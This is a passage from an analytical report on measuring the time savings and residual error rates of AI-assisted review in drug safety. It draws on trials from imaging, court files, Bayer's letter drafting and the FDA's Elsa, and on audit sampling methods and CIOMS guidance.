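The lung-pathology trial shows no sign of such a decline. Pathologists who had already used the program scored slightly higher without it (84.2%) than those who had never used it (82.3%), but they had used it for no more than two weeks.

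If the decline is real, a department that switches its tool off after a year to measure the benefit will overestimate it, because part of the drop in accuracy will come from skill its reviewers have lost. It should therefore measure their unaided accuracy before introducing the tool.

### From imaging to drug safety

None of the causality assessment studies by Abate, Heckmann, Lopez, Ha and their colleagues had the same reviewers grade the same reports with and without a tool. Imaging trials can only partly supply the missing evidence.

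The crossover design would work well for tasks whose answers are in the source documents. To test judgments of seriousness, two people who had never seen the tool's output could read each complete file and decide the correct answer. Eight reviewers would then judge the reports with and without the tool, a month apart. Rare cases are the main obstacle. If 2% of reports were serious, 658 reports would include only about 13 serious ones. Adding more serious reports would make the results more precise, but could also make reviewers more alert than they are at work.

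The size of the benefit in the lung trial doesn't apply to drug-safety review. The program in that trial was 97.7% accurate, compared with 83.2% for the pathologists, so they had a lot to gain by following it. In Ha and colleagues' study of causality grades, the best model disagreed with the experts' majority on about a fifth of the drug–event pairs. Drug-safety reviewers who followed such a tool as readily as the pathologists followed theirs might gain little or do worse.

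Causality assessment also lacks a later event that shows whether the drug caused the reaction in each case. Guo and colleagues excluded cases without a definitive diagnosis. In a separate part of their work that followed consecutive patients, this rule removed 136 of 386 biopsy cases. The same rule would remove most of the causality reports that experts grade "possible" or "probable". Occasionally a patient takes the drug again and the reaction returns, but doctors seldom repeat a suspect medicine on purpose.

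Later evidence sometimes shows whether a drug causes a particular side effect. For example, a study of hospital records that the tool never processed might establish that the new blood-pressure tablet causes fainting. Researchers could then check whether reviewers with the tool had flagged the risk sooner than those without it. But even a sound study wouldn't show whether the tablet or the antibiotic made the woman in Porto faint.

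A trial on individual causality grades could still measure how often reviewers notice the relevant facts, how often they change a grade after seeing the tool's, and whether those changes tend to rate the drug as a more or less likely cause, but it couldn't measure how accurate the grades are.

Finally, the doctors in these imaging studies had the source, such as a mammogram, in front of them, but a safety reviewer can read the tool's summary of an email without opening the email. The imaging results are therefore most relevant to reviewers who also read the source, and are probably too optimistic for those who rely on the summary.

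## Time savings and whether they hold at equal accuracy

The usual argument for using an AI tool in safety review is that it saves time, but whether it does depends on how much of the work is timed. Timing that ends when the tool produces its summary leaves out the time the reviewer spends checking the summary against the source and correcting it. Timing that ends when the reviewer signs off the case includes that work but still leaves out rework, such as a case that quality control sends back, and errors found months later.

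A reviewer who accepts the tool's summary of the Porto email and marks the case "non-serious" finishes quickly. If a colleague discovers the hospital stay in the autumn, he has to reopen and correct the case, send a late report and explain the delay to the regulator. A comparison of processing times won't include the hours he spends on this, because they go on his own timesheet.

### When errors cancel the saving

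Suppose a review takes 60 minutes without a tool and leaves 4% of final decisions wrong. With the tool it takes 36 minutes and leaves 8% wrong. Each error later costs the department 600 minutes. The full time per case is then

total time = review time + residual error rate × later cost of an error

| | Review time | Later cost of errors | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 60 min | 4% × 600 = 24 min | 84 min |
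| With the tool | 36 min | 8% × 600 = 48 min | 84 min |
| With the tool and 15 minutes of checking | 51 min | 4% × 600 = 24 min | 75 min |

The tool cuts review time by 40% but doesn't reduce the total time the department spends. If 15 minutes of checking brings the error rate back to 4%, the total falls to 75 minutes, a saving of 11%. But a manager who saw only the review times would want to drop the check, because it seems to shrink the saving from 40% to 15%.

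Whether the tool saves time overall depends on how much time is lost to each error. Dividing the minutes saved by the rise in the error rate gives the break-even point, here 24 / 0.04 = 600 minutes per error. If each error lost 200 minutes, the total time would be 52 minutes with the unchecked tool and 68 with no tool, and the extra check would take more time than it saved. If each error lost 1,200 minutes, the unchecked tool would be slower, at 132 minutes compared with 108 for no tool.

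Errors that nobody finds add nothing to the department's recorded time. If colleagues discovered only half the errors in the example, the recorded totals would be 72 minutes without the tool and 60 with it, an apparent saving of 17%, although the number of wrong decisions would be unchanged. A department can therefore improve its figures by looking for errors less often. In drug safety, undiscovered errors may be the worst kind because they can delay a warning indefinitely, so a calculation in minutes gives only a lower limit on the harm from errors.

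### Follow-up letters at Bayer

Few studies have timed pharmacovigilance work with a language model. One comes from Bayer's safety department in France, where an officer writes to the doctor or patient who sent a case report if it lacks important details. The department began using MyGenAssist, Bayer's internal version of ChatGPT, to draft these letters from a template and a list of questions. An officer then checked and edited each draft.

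*Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* (Benaïche, 2025) compared 48 cases from nine weeks without the tool to 74 cases from the next nine weeks with it. Average time per case fell from 22.25 minutes to 16.97. After adjustment for the officer, the type of recipient and the number of questions, the saving was 23.3% (95% confidence interval 13.8% to 32.8%). Timing ended when the officer had sent the letter and filled in the database, so it included checking and editing.

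All three officers worked without the tool first and with it second, although the paper calls this a crossover study. One was a newcomer, who would probably have got faster anyway. The department also handled about 50% more cases in the second period, which may have made the officers hurry. Benaïche argues, plausibly, that a saving of more than five minutes is too large for unmeasured factors to explain. The department assigned cases at random, so the newcomer presumably handled about a third of them and would have had to become some 16 minutes faster per case to produce the whole saving alone. The tool probably saved time, though perhaps less than 23%.

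The study includes no error rate. Benaïche chose not to analyse the quality of the drafts because an officer had to assess every letter before sending it. This assumes that officers catch the tool's errors, which an evaluation should test.

In the study, people replied to 42% of the letters written without the tool and 36% of those written with it. Benaïche concludes that the tool didn't change the reply rate, but with so few letters, the true difference could be anywhere from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 13. If the observed drop were real, the time saving would disappear once each lost reply took up more than about 100 minutes of the department's time.

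Replies are also a poor measure of a draft's accuracy. If the draft leaves out the question about other medicines, the patient may still answer promptly, but the officer won't learn about the antibiotic.

### Court files, with speed and accuracy both measured

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a US court can rule for the creditor by default. Court staff first check that the filing meets the legal requirements, such as evidence for the date of the last payment. As in safety review, they have to find specific facts in long documents. The files average about 55 pages, and attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend about four minutes on each.

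In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 law students to review default judgment files with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and linked its explanation to quotes and tables in the file. Three trained research assistants reviewed each file separately, and their majority answer served as the reference standard.

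| 204 case reviews in each group | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per requirement | 88% | 94% |
| Time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Objections to requirements that were satisfied | about 144 | about 76 |

(The counts in the last two rows are estimates from the published rates.)

Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%), and their error rate fell by almost half. The measured time included reading the recommendation and deciding whether to accept it. Because students took less time and made fewer errors of both kinds, working with the assistant was better in this experiment, however serious each kind of error is.

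Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary objections. Students with the assistant missed eight fewer defects, but six of those eight concerned a single requirement. Eleven files had the most serious defects, which should have prevented any judgment. Students caught about nine of these with the assistant and eight without it. A safety department cares most about missed serious cases, so it would want far more evidence that the assistant helps catch them.

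The time limit may have added to the accuracy gain. Students had ten minutes per file, and the study's website marked any requirement they hadn't reached as satisfied. Anyone who ran out of time therefore missed every remaining defect, and this was more likely to happen to the slower group.

The court might not save any time. At 37 seconds for each of seven requirements, students with the assistant took about 4.3 minutes per file, slightly longer than the court's attorneys take now. But the attorneys' speed seems to reduce their accuracy. In a sample of 92 files, the court had granted every request for a default judgment, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Experienced attorneys might work faster with the assistant than students did, and a year-long study at the court is planned.

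The assistant saved the most time, 30% to 34%, on requirements where students had to search many pages for a fact. It saved 7% and 18% on two others, where the relevant page was easy to find or the reasoning was the hard part, but neither saving could be distinguished from chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest using assistants for tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

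They also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut review time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. If safety reviewers behave the same way, a tool that highlights the hospital stay in the Porto email would help them more than one that summarises it. The court assistant also worked through a fixed list of requirements, so it couldn't skip one unnoticed, whereas a free-form summary can leave out the antibiotic.

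Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. They used it for only one session, and Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on it too much or too little over weeks and months.

### From days to minutes at the FDA

The boldest claims about time savings come from the FDA. In a press release about its first pilot of AI-assisted scientific review, the FDA (2025) quoted a deputy director who said that review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. When the agency launched Elsa, its internal AI tool, in June 2025, Commissioner Marty Makary said a reviewer had told him that "what took him two to three days, now takes six minutes" (Al-Faruque, 2025). That reviewer may be the deputy director quoted in the press release.

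Neither announcement gives an error rate or the number of reviews behind the comparison. A person can read perhaps 1,500 words in six minutes, so the reviewer can't have checked the result by rereading material that used to take him days. Either he could verify the result at a glance, or the six minutes didn't include verification, or nobody verified it.

The drop from two days to six minutes, a cut of more than 99%, also cannot apply to whole reviews. Agency officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance documents, regulatory history and submissions, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). Even if Elsa did all of that instantly and without mistakes, a review would still take about half as long as before.

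FDA staff gave mixed early accounts of Elsa, the agency's AI tool. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a reviewer who uploaded test reports, queried them, checked the answers and found two minor mistakes. Two senior officials said that Elsa had named a former commissioner as the current one. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, CNN spoke to six current and former employees in July 2025. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said that it made up studies. One told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

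We can't infer an error rate from these accounts, just as we can't infer an average time saving from Makary's anecdote. They concern an early version of the tool, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters. They do show why time spent checking has to be counted, because an invented study could do a great deal of harm if the reviewer doesn't look it up and find that it doesn't exist.

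The agency answered that its staff would check. Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025) reports that Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer at the time, said Elsa could hallucinate, but not when it was working from document libraries and had to cite them. He added that work passes through several layers of people before the agency releases it. Requiring citations should prevent invented studies, but a real document can still seem to support a wrong claim, as it did in the dermatology experiment. Additional layers of review also help less if everyone reads the same summary.

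In May 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 and stated that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" (FDA, 2026). If experts verify all the inputs, they have to read the source material and lose much of the time saved on reading. The statement and the six-minute figure could both be true of different tasks, but they can't both describe a reviewer who uses Elsa to get through a long submission. The press release doesn't give the time that verification takes or the number of errors it has caught.

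In one respect, the same upgrade made unchecked output more likely. Reviewers previously had to upload documents to Elsa, so they at least knew which ones it was using. The agency has begun connecting Elsa to a platform that combines more than 40 data sources, so staff can query documents they have never opened.

Walsh's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*, in The Decoder, reports that more than 80% of FDA staff regularly used generative AI by April 2026, up from about 1% in early 2025. That growth isn't evidence of accuracy, because people use tools that save them effort whether or not the results are correct. The figure also covers generative AI in general, not Elsa specifically.

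The only accuracy figure from officials is for a different task, redacting confidential information. They told the conference covered by Skadden that AI-assisted redaction was 98% accurate. If confidential passages are rare, the program could have missed a large share of them and still reached that figure.

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of Elsa's outputs. GAO's *Strategic Plan*, released by the congressional watchdog in November 2026, examined the FDA's technology planning and how it tracks five large investments, rather than the accuracy of any tool's answers. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* describes an inspector general's report on AI chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department had no way to identify which records staff had created with AI, so it couldn't check them for safety problems.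 It therefore couldn't have counted the later effects of these tools' errors, even if it had timed the work carefully.

Most of the officials who made the claims about Elsa have since left the FDA, so undocumented details, such as which task took six minutes, are hard to check. Makary resigned in May 2026, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Walsh and the acting chief information officer had also left by July. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. In September the agency appointed Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. Hindustan Times' *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA commissioner* reports that Diamantas was also leaving at the end of November.

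AskFDALabel, another FDA tool, uses a language model to find information in drug labels. It reportedly processed 211 drugs in 15 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 hours by hand. That is about four seconds per drug instead of 11 to 17 minutes. Nobody can check a label in four seconds, so the 15 minutes must be the tool's running time, not the time for a finished review. If a person then spent five minutes checking each drug, the job would take almost 18 hours and the saving would fall from 99% to between 55% and 70%. That would still be a large saving if the checked results were as accurate as those produced by hand.

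### What a speed claim has to report

At a minimum, a claim that a tool saves time at equal accuracy should report:

- the task, the number and mix of cases, and when the clock started and stopped, with checking and correction included;
- a comparison with similar cases that people reviewed without the tool, preferably in the same period and assigned at random;
- the residual error rate with and without the tool, scored against a reference standard made without it, with missed serious cases counted separately;
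- confidence intervals for the difference in time and the difference in errors;
- the time people later spent on errors, or an explicit assumption about it, so that readers can calculate the break-even point.

| | MyGenAssist | Court assistant | Elsa's "six minutes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 122 | 408 reviews | One reviewer's account |
| Comparison | The same officers, earlier | Randomised group | The reviewer's own estimate |
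| Checking included in the time | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Errors left after review | Not measured | Measured | Not given |
| Later cost of errors | Not measured | Not measured | Not given |

A safety department will usually find time much easier to measure than accuracy. Bayer's 122 cases were enough to detect a difference in minutes, but an error that occurs in 4% of cases would appear only about five times among them. It is possible to follow cases long enough to find later errors. The Swedish screening trial did so, and reported interval cancers as well as the reduction in reading.

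A study of time savings has to be large enough to rule out the rise in errors that would cancel them. In the worked example, that break-even rise is four percentage points. If the true error rate is 4% with and without the tool, a study needs about 380 cases in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise that large. Smaller savings are harder to confirm because a smaller rise in errors cancels them. At the same 600 minutes per error, a rise of 0.9 points would cancel Bayer's saving of 5.3 minutes, and ruling that out would take about 7,800 cases in each group. The French department had between 767 and 1,258 such cases a year, so it would need more than a decade to collect enough. It could still have someone grade a sample of letters without knowing which ones the tool had drafted. That would reveal a large loss of quality, but it couldn't establish that the letters were as accurate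 as before.

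## Audits of AI tools in daily use

A trial or timing study covers only a few weeks of testing. Afterwards, the supplier updates the model, the company launches medicines in new countries, and reviewers get used to the tool. An audit measures how many errors are getting through now by having people reread a sample of cases. The sample has to include cases that nobody had a reason to look at again.

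### How to run an audit

1. Choose a period and define what counts as an error. Keep a copy of the tool's output and the department's final decision for every report.
2. Have a computer draw reports at random from each group that the department handles differently, such as flagged and unflagged reports.
3. Give two reviewers the original email or letter without the tool's output or the earlier decision, and have them judge it separately.
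4. Have a third person, who hasn't seen the tool's output either, settle their disagreements. If she can't settle a case, list it as unsettled and don't credit the tool with it.
5. Compare the settled answers with the tool's outputs to get the tool's error rate, and with the final decisions to get the residual error rate.
6. Weight the results back to all reports. If the department audited n of the N reports in a group, each audited report stands for N/n reports.

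The last step matters a great deal for the triage tool described earlier, which flags 500 of 10,000 reports, finds 80 of the 100 serious ones and misses 20. Suppose the department audits 100 flagged and 500 unflagged reports, and the auditors find 16 serious reports among the flagged ones and one among the unflagged. The tool flagged 16 of these 17, an apparent sensitivity of 94%. But each flagged report in the sample represents five reports, and each unflagged one represents 19. The estimated totals are therefore 80 serious reports found and 19 missed, which gives a sensitivity of 81%, close to the true 80%.

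### What a clean audit rules out

If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, which gives the rule of three: after a clean audit of n cases, the error rate could still be as high as

3 / n

with 95% confidence. A clean audit of 300 cases therefore still allows an error rate of about 1%. Among the 9,500 unflagged reports, 1% would be 95 missed serious reports, more than the 80 the tool finds.

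A single random audit of 500 unflagged reports can't distinguish a good triage tool from a poor one. About a third of the time, the audit finds none of the 20 reports the tool missed. By the rule of three, there could then be up to 57 missed reports, and the tool's sensitivity could be as low as 58%. If the audit finds one, the estimate is 19 missed reports, but the 95% interval runs from one to about 105, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 43% to 99%.

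The rule also applies to tests before deployment. To show that the language model tested by Glaser and colleagues misses no more than 1% of adverse events, it would have to be tested without a miss on 300 abstracts that report one, instead of the 25 in their sample. If such abstracts were as common as in that sample, a specialist would have to read about 1,070 abstracts to find 300.

### Sampling where errors are likely

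A triage tool usually gives each report a score and flags those above a threshold, so it makes sense to look for misses among the reports just below it. Suppose 1,500 of the unflagged reports are just below the threshold and include 16 of the 20 serious reports the tool missed, while the other 8,000 include four. The department can audit 500 reports.

| Unflagged reports audited | Misses found, on average | Chance of finding none | Standard error of the estimated total |
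|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from all 9,500 | 1.1 | 34% | 19 |
| 250 borderline, 250 others | 2.8 | 5% | 14 |
| 400 borderline, 100 others | 4.3 | under 1% | 19 |

The audit in the last row finds four times as many misses as the one in the first, but its estimate of the total is no more precise. It includes only 100 reports from the large group, so each one represents 80, and a single miss among them adds 80 to the estimate. A department should concentrate on the borderline reports if it wants examples to learn from, and divide the audit more evenly if it wants to know how many serious reports it is missing.

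The groups can also be based on features other than score, because errors are plausible in long emails, translated reports and reports about newly launched medicines. But every group should be sampled, because a tool can be wrong even when its score is far from the threshold. If it processes only the first page, for example, it may give the Porto email a very low score.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food-benefit payments, shows the problem with reviewing only the cases a tool flags. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the error target if the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, and 21 did if it flagged all of them. When people also carried out ordinary reviews, the figures were 25 and 27. Adding ordinary reviews to the weaker tool therefore worked better than relying on the stronger tool alone, because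 some kinds of error never produced a flag. The counts depend on the simulation's assumptions, but reviewing only flagged cases has the same problem with any tool that can't detect some kinds of error.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it by reducing the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

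Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

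In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

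If the same thing happens in safety review, a more accurate tool can lower the error detection rate without making reviewers less skilled. Suppose a tool is wrong in 2% of its outputs and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, which leaves 0.6% of the outputs wrong. A new version is wrong in only 1%, but reviewers now see errors half as often and catch only 40% of them. This still leaves 0.6% of the outputs wrong, so the department's decisions are no better.

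Experiments on automation suggest the same. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites one in which people caught more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Most of the low-prevalence experiments used images, though, while a reviewer who compares a form with an email works through fields. The size of the effect on safety reviewers is unknown.

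An auditor who reads 500 unflagged reports in a row, only one of them serious, may miss it because serious reports are so rare, as with the mammographers in the clinic. Mixing in the flagged reports without labeling them raises the share of serious reports in the earlier sample from 0.2% to almost 3%. It also keeps auditors from guessing the tool's answer.

Searching before seeing the computer's marks may also help. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, showed people the marks either together with a mammogram or after they had searched it themselves. Searching first reduced misses overall without adding false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few called them up.

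### Planted cases

Airport security measures how well screeners detect threats on the job with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below the standard have to take more training.

A safety department could measure how often reviewers catch the tool's errors by taking a past case, putting a known error into the tool's draft and sending it through the normal queue. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, a random audit would need to cover about 2,500 outputs to include 50 errors. The department would have to remove every planted case before it reached a regulator or the signal statistics, because otherwise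 it would add false reports to the safety data.

Planted cases also change the behaviour they are used to measure. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls. The researchers mixed 50 planted displays, all containing a T, into 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained one. This raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25%, and students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

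In a later experiment, 81 participants looked for either a T or an O, one of which made up 80% of the planted targets.

| Targets found in ordinary displays | Without planted displays | With planted displays |
|---|---|---|
| Both letters | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| The letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| The letter planted seldom | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The last difference could be due to chance. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar items. A department that planted only missing hospital stays might therefore train its reviewers to look for hospital stays, and then report a detection rate that doesn't apply to missing antibiotics. The planted errors need to be varied, and rare enough that the workload still resembles the normal one.

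Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they have missed a planted target, although the benefit didn't clearly depend on the immediate feedback. Feedback on every case may backfire, because Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after each trial, presumably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there.

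Evidence that planted cases improve real work is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. Those bursts also raised false alarms, while Becker's planted displays did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted cases are therefore most clearly useful for measurement, and a department shouldn't drop a second independent reader because it has started planting errors.

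### What CIOMS recommends

The CIOMS report of December 2025 advises departments to match human oversight to the harm an undetected mistake could do. A department might start by having people check a high proportion of outputs. It could check fewer, or less thoroughly, once experts have examined samples and the tool has met targets set in advance. If a tool that judges seriousness starts missing serious cases, the report suggests that people review every case labelled non-serious until they understand the problem.

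That is a sensible emergency measure, but it depends on someone noticing the misses. CIOMS points out that annotating everything a tool has highlighted measures its precision but can't be used to estimate its recall. A department that audits only flagged reports could therefore follow much of the advice without learning that it needed the emergency measure.

To counter automation bias, CIOMS proposes having trainees verify simulated false positives. This would teach them to challenge false alarms, but the more dangerous error in safety review is usually a serious case that the tool classifies as non-serious, or a fact that it omits from its summary. Training sets should include these errors too. A good score in training is also weak evidence of vigilance in routine work, because trainees expect errors.

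CIOMS mentions the low-prevalence effect and says that highly accurate tools may need their own monitoring strategies because of it. It also recommends continuing to monitor a tool after it has outperformed people in testing, and checking whatever changed each time the tool is modified.

One check is to rerun cases with known answers after every change. This takes little effort and will catch an update that breaks something, but it can't detect a change in the incoming reports, because the test cases stay the same. Niklas Noren, head of research at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, warns in the centre's Drug Safety Matters podcast (*How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*) that such a change can shift performance even if nobody touches the model. He recommends that departments pilot a tool on their own data before adopting it and, for critical systems, control when the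 model is updated.

Noren also cautions against excessive checking. He says departments already accept some variation among people and may not repeat their whole quality control whenever someone new joins. But unlike a new colleague's bad habit, which affects only her own cases, a bad update affects every case the tool handles.

Detecting such a change can take months. If the triage tool's sensitivity fell from 80% to 50%, a monthly audit of 500 unflagged reports would find an average of 2.6 misses instead of 1.1. About a quarter of the time, it would still find one or none. Over six months, the expected total would be about 16 misses instead of six, a much clearer difference, but by then about 180 more serious reports would have gone unread.

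CIOMS says that evaluations of tools that assist a reviewer should focus on the person and tool together. They should account for differences in skill between reviewers, use people with the same qualifications as the eventual users, and consider whether errors are easy to spot and whether the whole process beats a fully manual one. CIOMS acknowledges that pharmacovigilance has little experience with such studies. It also notes that if the pair is meant to outperform unassisted experts, those experts' answers may not be good enough to serve as the reference standard.

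The CIOMS report sets no audit size and no maximum rate of missed serious cases. Noren explains that the working group avoided detailed specifications because CIOMS doesn't update its reports after publication. Leaving out specifics will help the principles last, but each department must choose its own numbers, and one that wants to reduce checking quickly can choose lenient ones.

### What regulators expect

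The European Medicines Agency's reflection paper of September 2024 makes companies responsible for validating, monitoring and documenting the performance of the AI they use in pharmacovigilance. Durand (2025), an official in the agency's pharmacovigilance office, emphasised testing under realistic conditions, special attention to rare events, and monitoring for declining performance and changes in the data in the presentation *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*. The slides summarise the CIOMS draft and are not formal agency policy.

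In its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, the FDA asks for evidence that a model is credible for a stated use, with more evidence where a wrong output would do more harm. Like the European paper, the guidance sets no sample size for audits. On its website, the FDA (2026) calls a regulatory framework for the technology a key priority. Under an executive order, US agencies now write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". FDA documents will use both terms during the transition, so anyone looking for the agency's rules has to search for both.

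### Published monitoring and automatic guardrails

No company or regulator appears to have published a random, blind audit of any drug-safety tool in routine use, including Elsa, the FDA's own assistant. The companies in the CIOMS report come closest, but their counts of corrections omit any errors that staff missed.

In *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2025) built automatic checks meant to stop errors by a language model that turns case reports into English narratives. One check rejects documents that don't look like safety reports. Another looks for incorrect drug names and side-effect terms in the model's output, and a third marks passages where that output is uncertain.

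Such checks run the same way on every case, so they suit rare, mechanical errors such as an invented drug name. A program that compares the names in both directions can also detect that a summary has left out the antibiotic. It would be more likely to miss a hospital stay that the Porto pharmacist mentions in ordinary words, or a false sentence that contains a correct drug name. Guardrails therefore change which errors remain, and only an audit can count them. Auditors can usefully sample the uncertain passages more heavily.

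### Whether audits use up the saved time

The obvious objection to all this is that a department buys a tool to save time and then spends the time on audits. Whether that is true depends on four numbers:

share of the saving spent = (cases audited × minutes per audit) / (cases processed × minutes saved per case)

Suppose the triage tool saves ten minutes on each of the 9,500 reports that nobody reads, or about 1,580 hours. If two people each spend ten minutes on every audited report, an audit of 600 reports takes 200 hours, or 13% of the time saved, plus a little for settling disagreements. A department with a tenth as many reports would save only 158 hours, so the same audit would take more time than the tool saved. Shrinking the audit in proportion would make the estimate less precise, because for rare errors precision depends mostly on how many cases the auditors read, and hardly on how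 many the department processes.

When a tool saves little time per case, an audit can take about as long as the tool saves in a year. Bayer's French safety department saved about 5.3 minutes on each follow-up letter, or between 68 and 111 hours a year at its volume of work. If two people each spent ten minutes judging a letter, an audit of 300 letters would take 100 hours. An audit of 60 letters would take 20 hours, but if it found no errors, the true error rate could still be 5%.

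A department can lower the cost by having one blind reviewer check every sampled case and a second check a random subset, plus every case where the first disagrees with the tool. The random subset is necessary because the first reviewer and the tool may agree on a wrong answer. Companies that use the same supplier's tool could also pool their audits, provided they give separate results for types of report that only some of them receive.

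A random audit is a very inefficient way to find individual errors. In the triage example, two reviewers spend about 167 hours on the unflagged reports for each serious one they find, or about 39 hours if they concentrate on the borderline group. The audit is more useful for deciding how to use the tool. If reviewers estimate from the audit that the tool misses a fifth of the serious reports, the department can lower the threshold and have people read another 1,500 borderline reports. That takes 250 hours and finds 16 of the 20 missed reports. After subtracting the time for this extra reading and the audit, more than 1,100 of the 1,580 hours saved remain.
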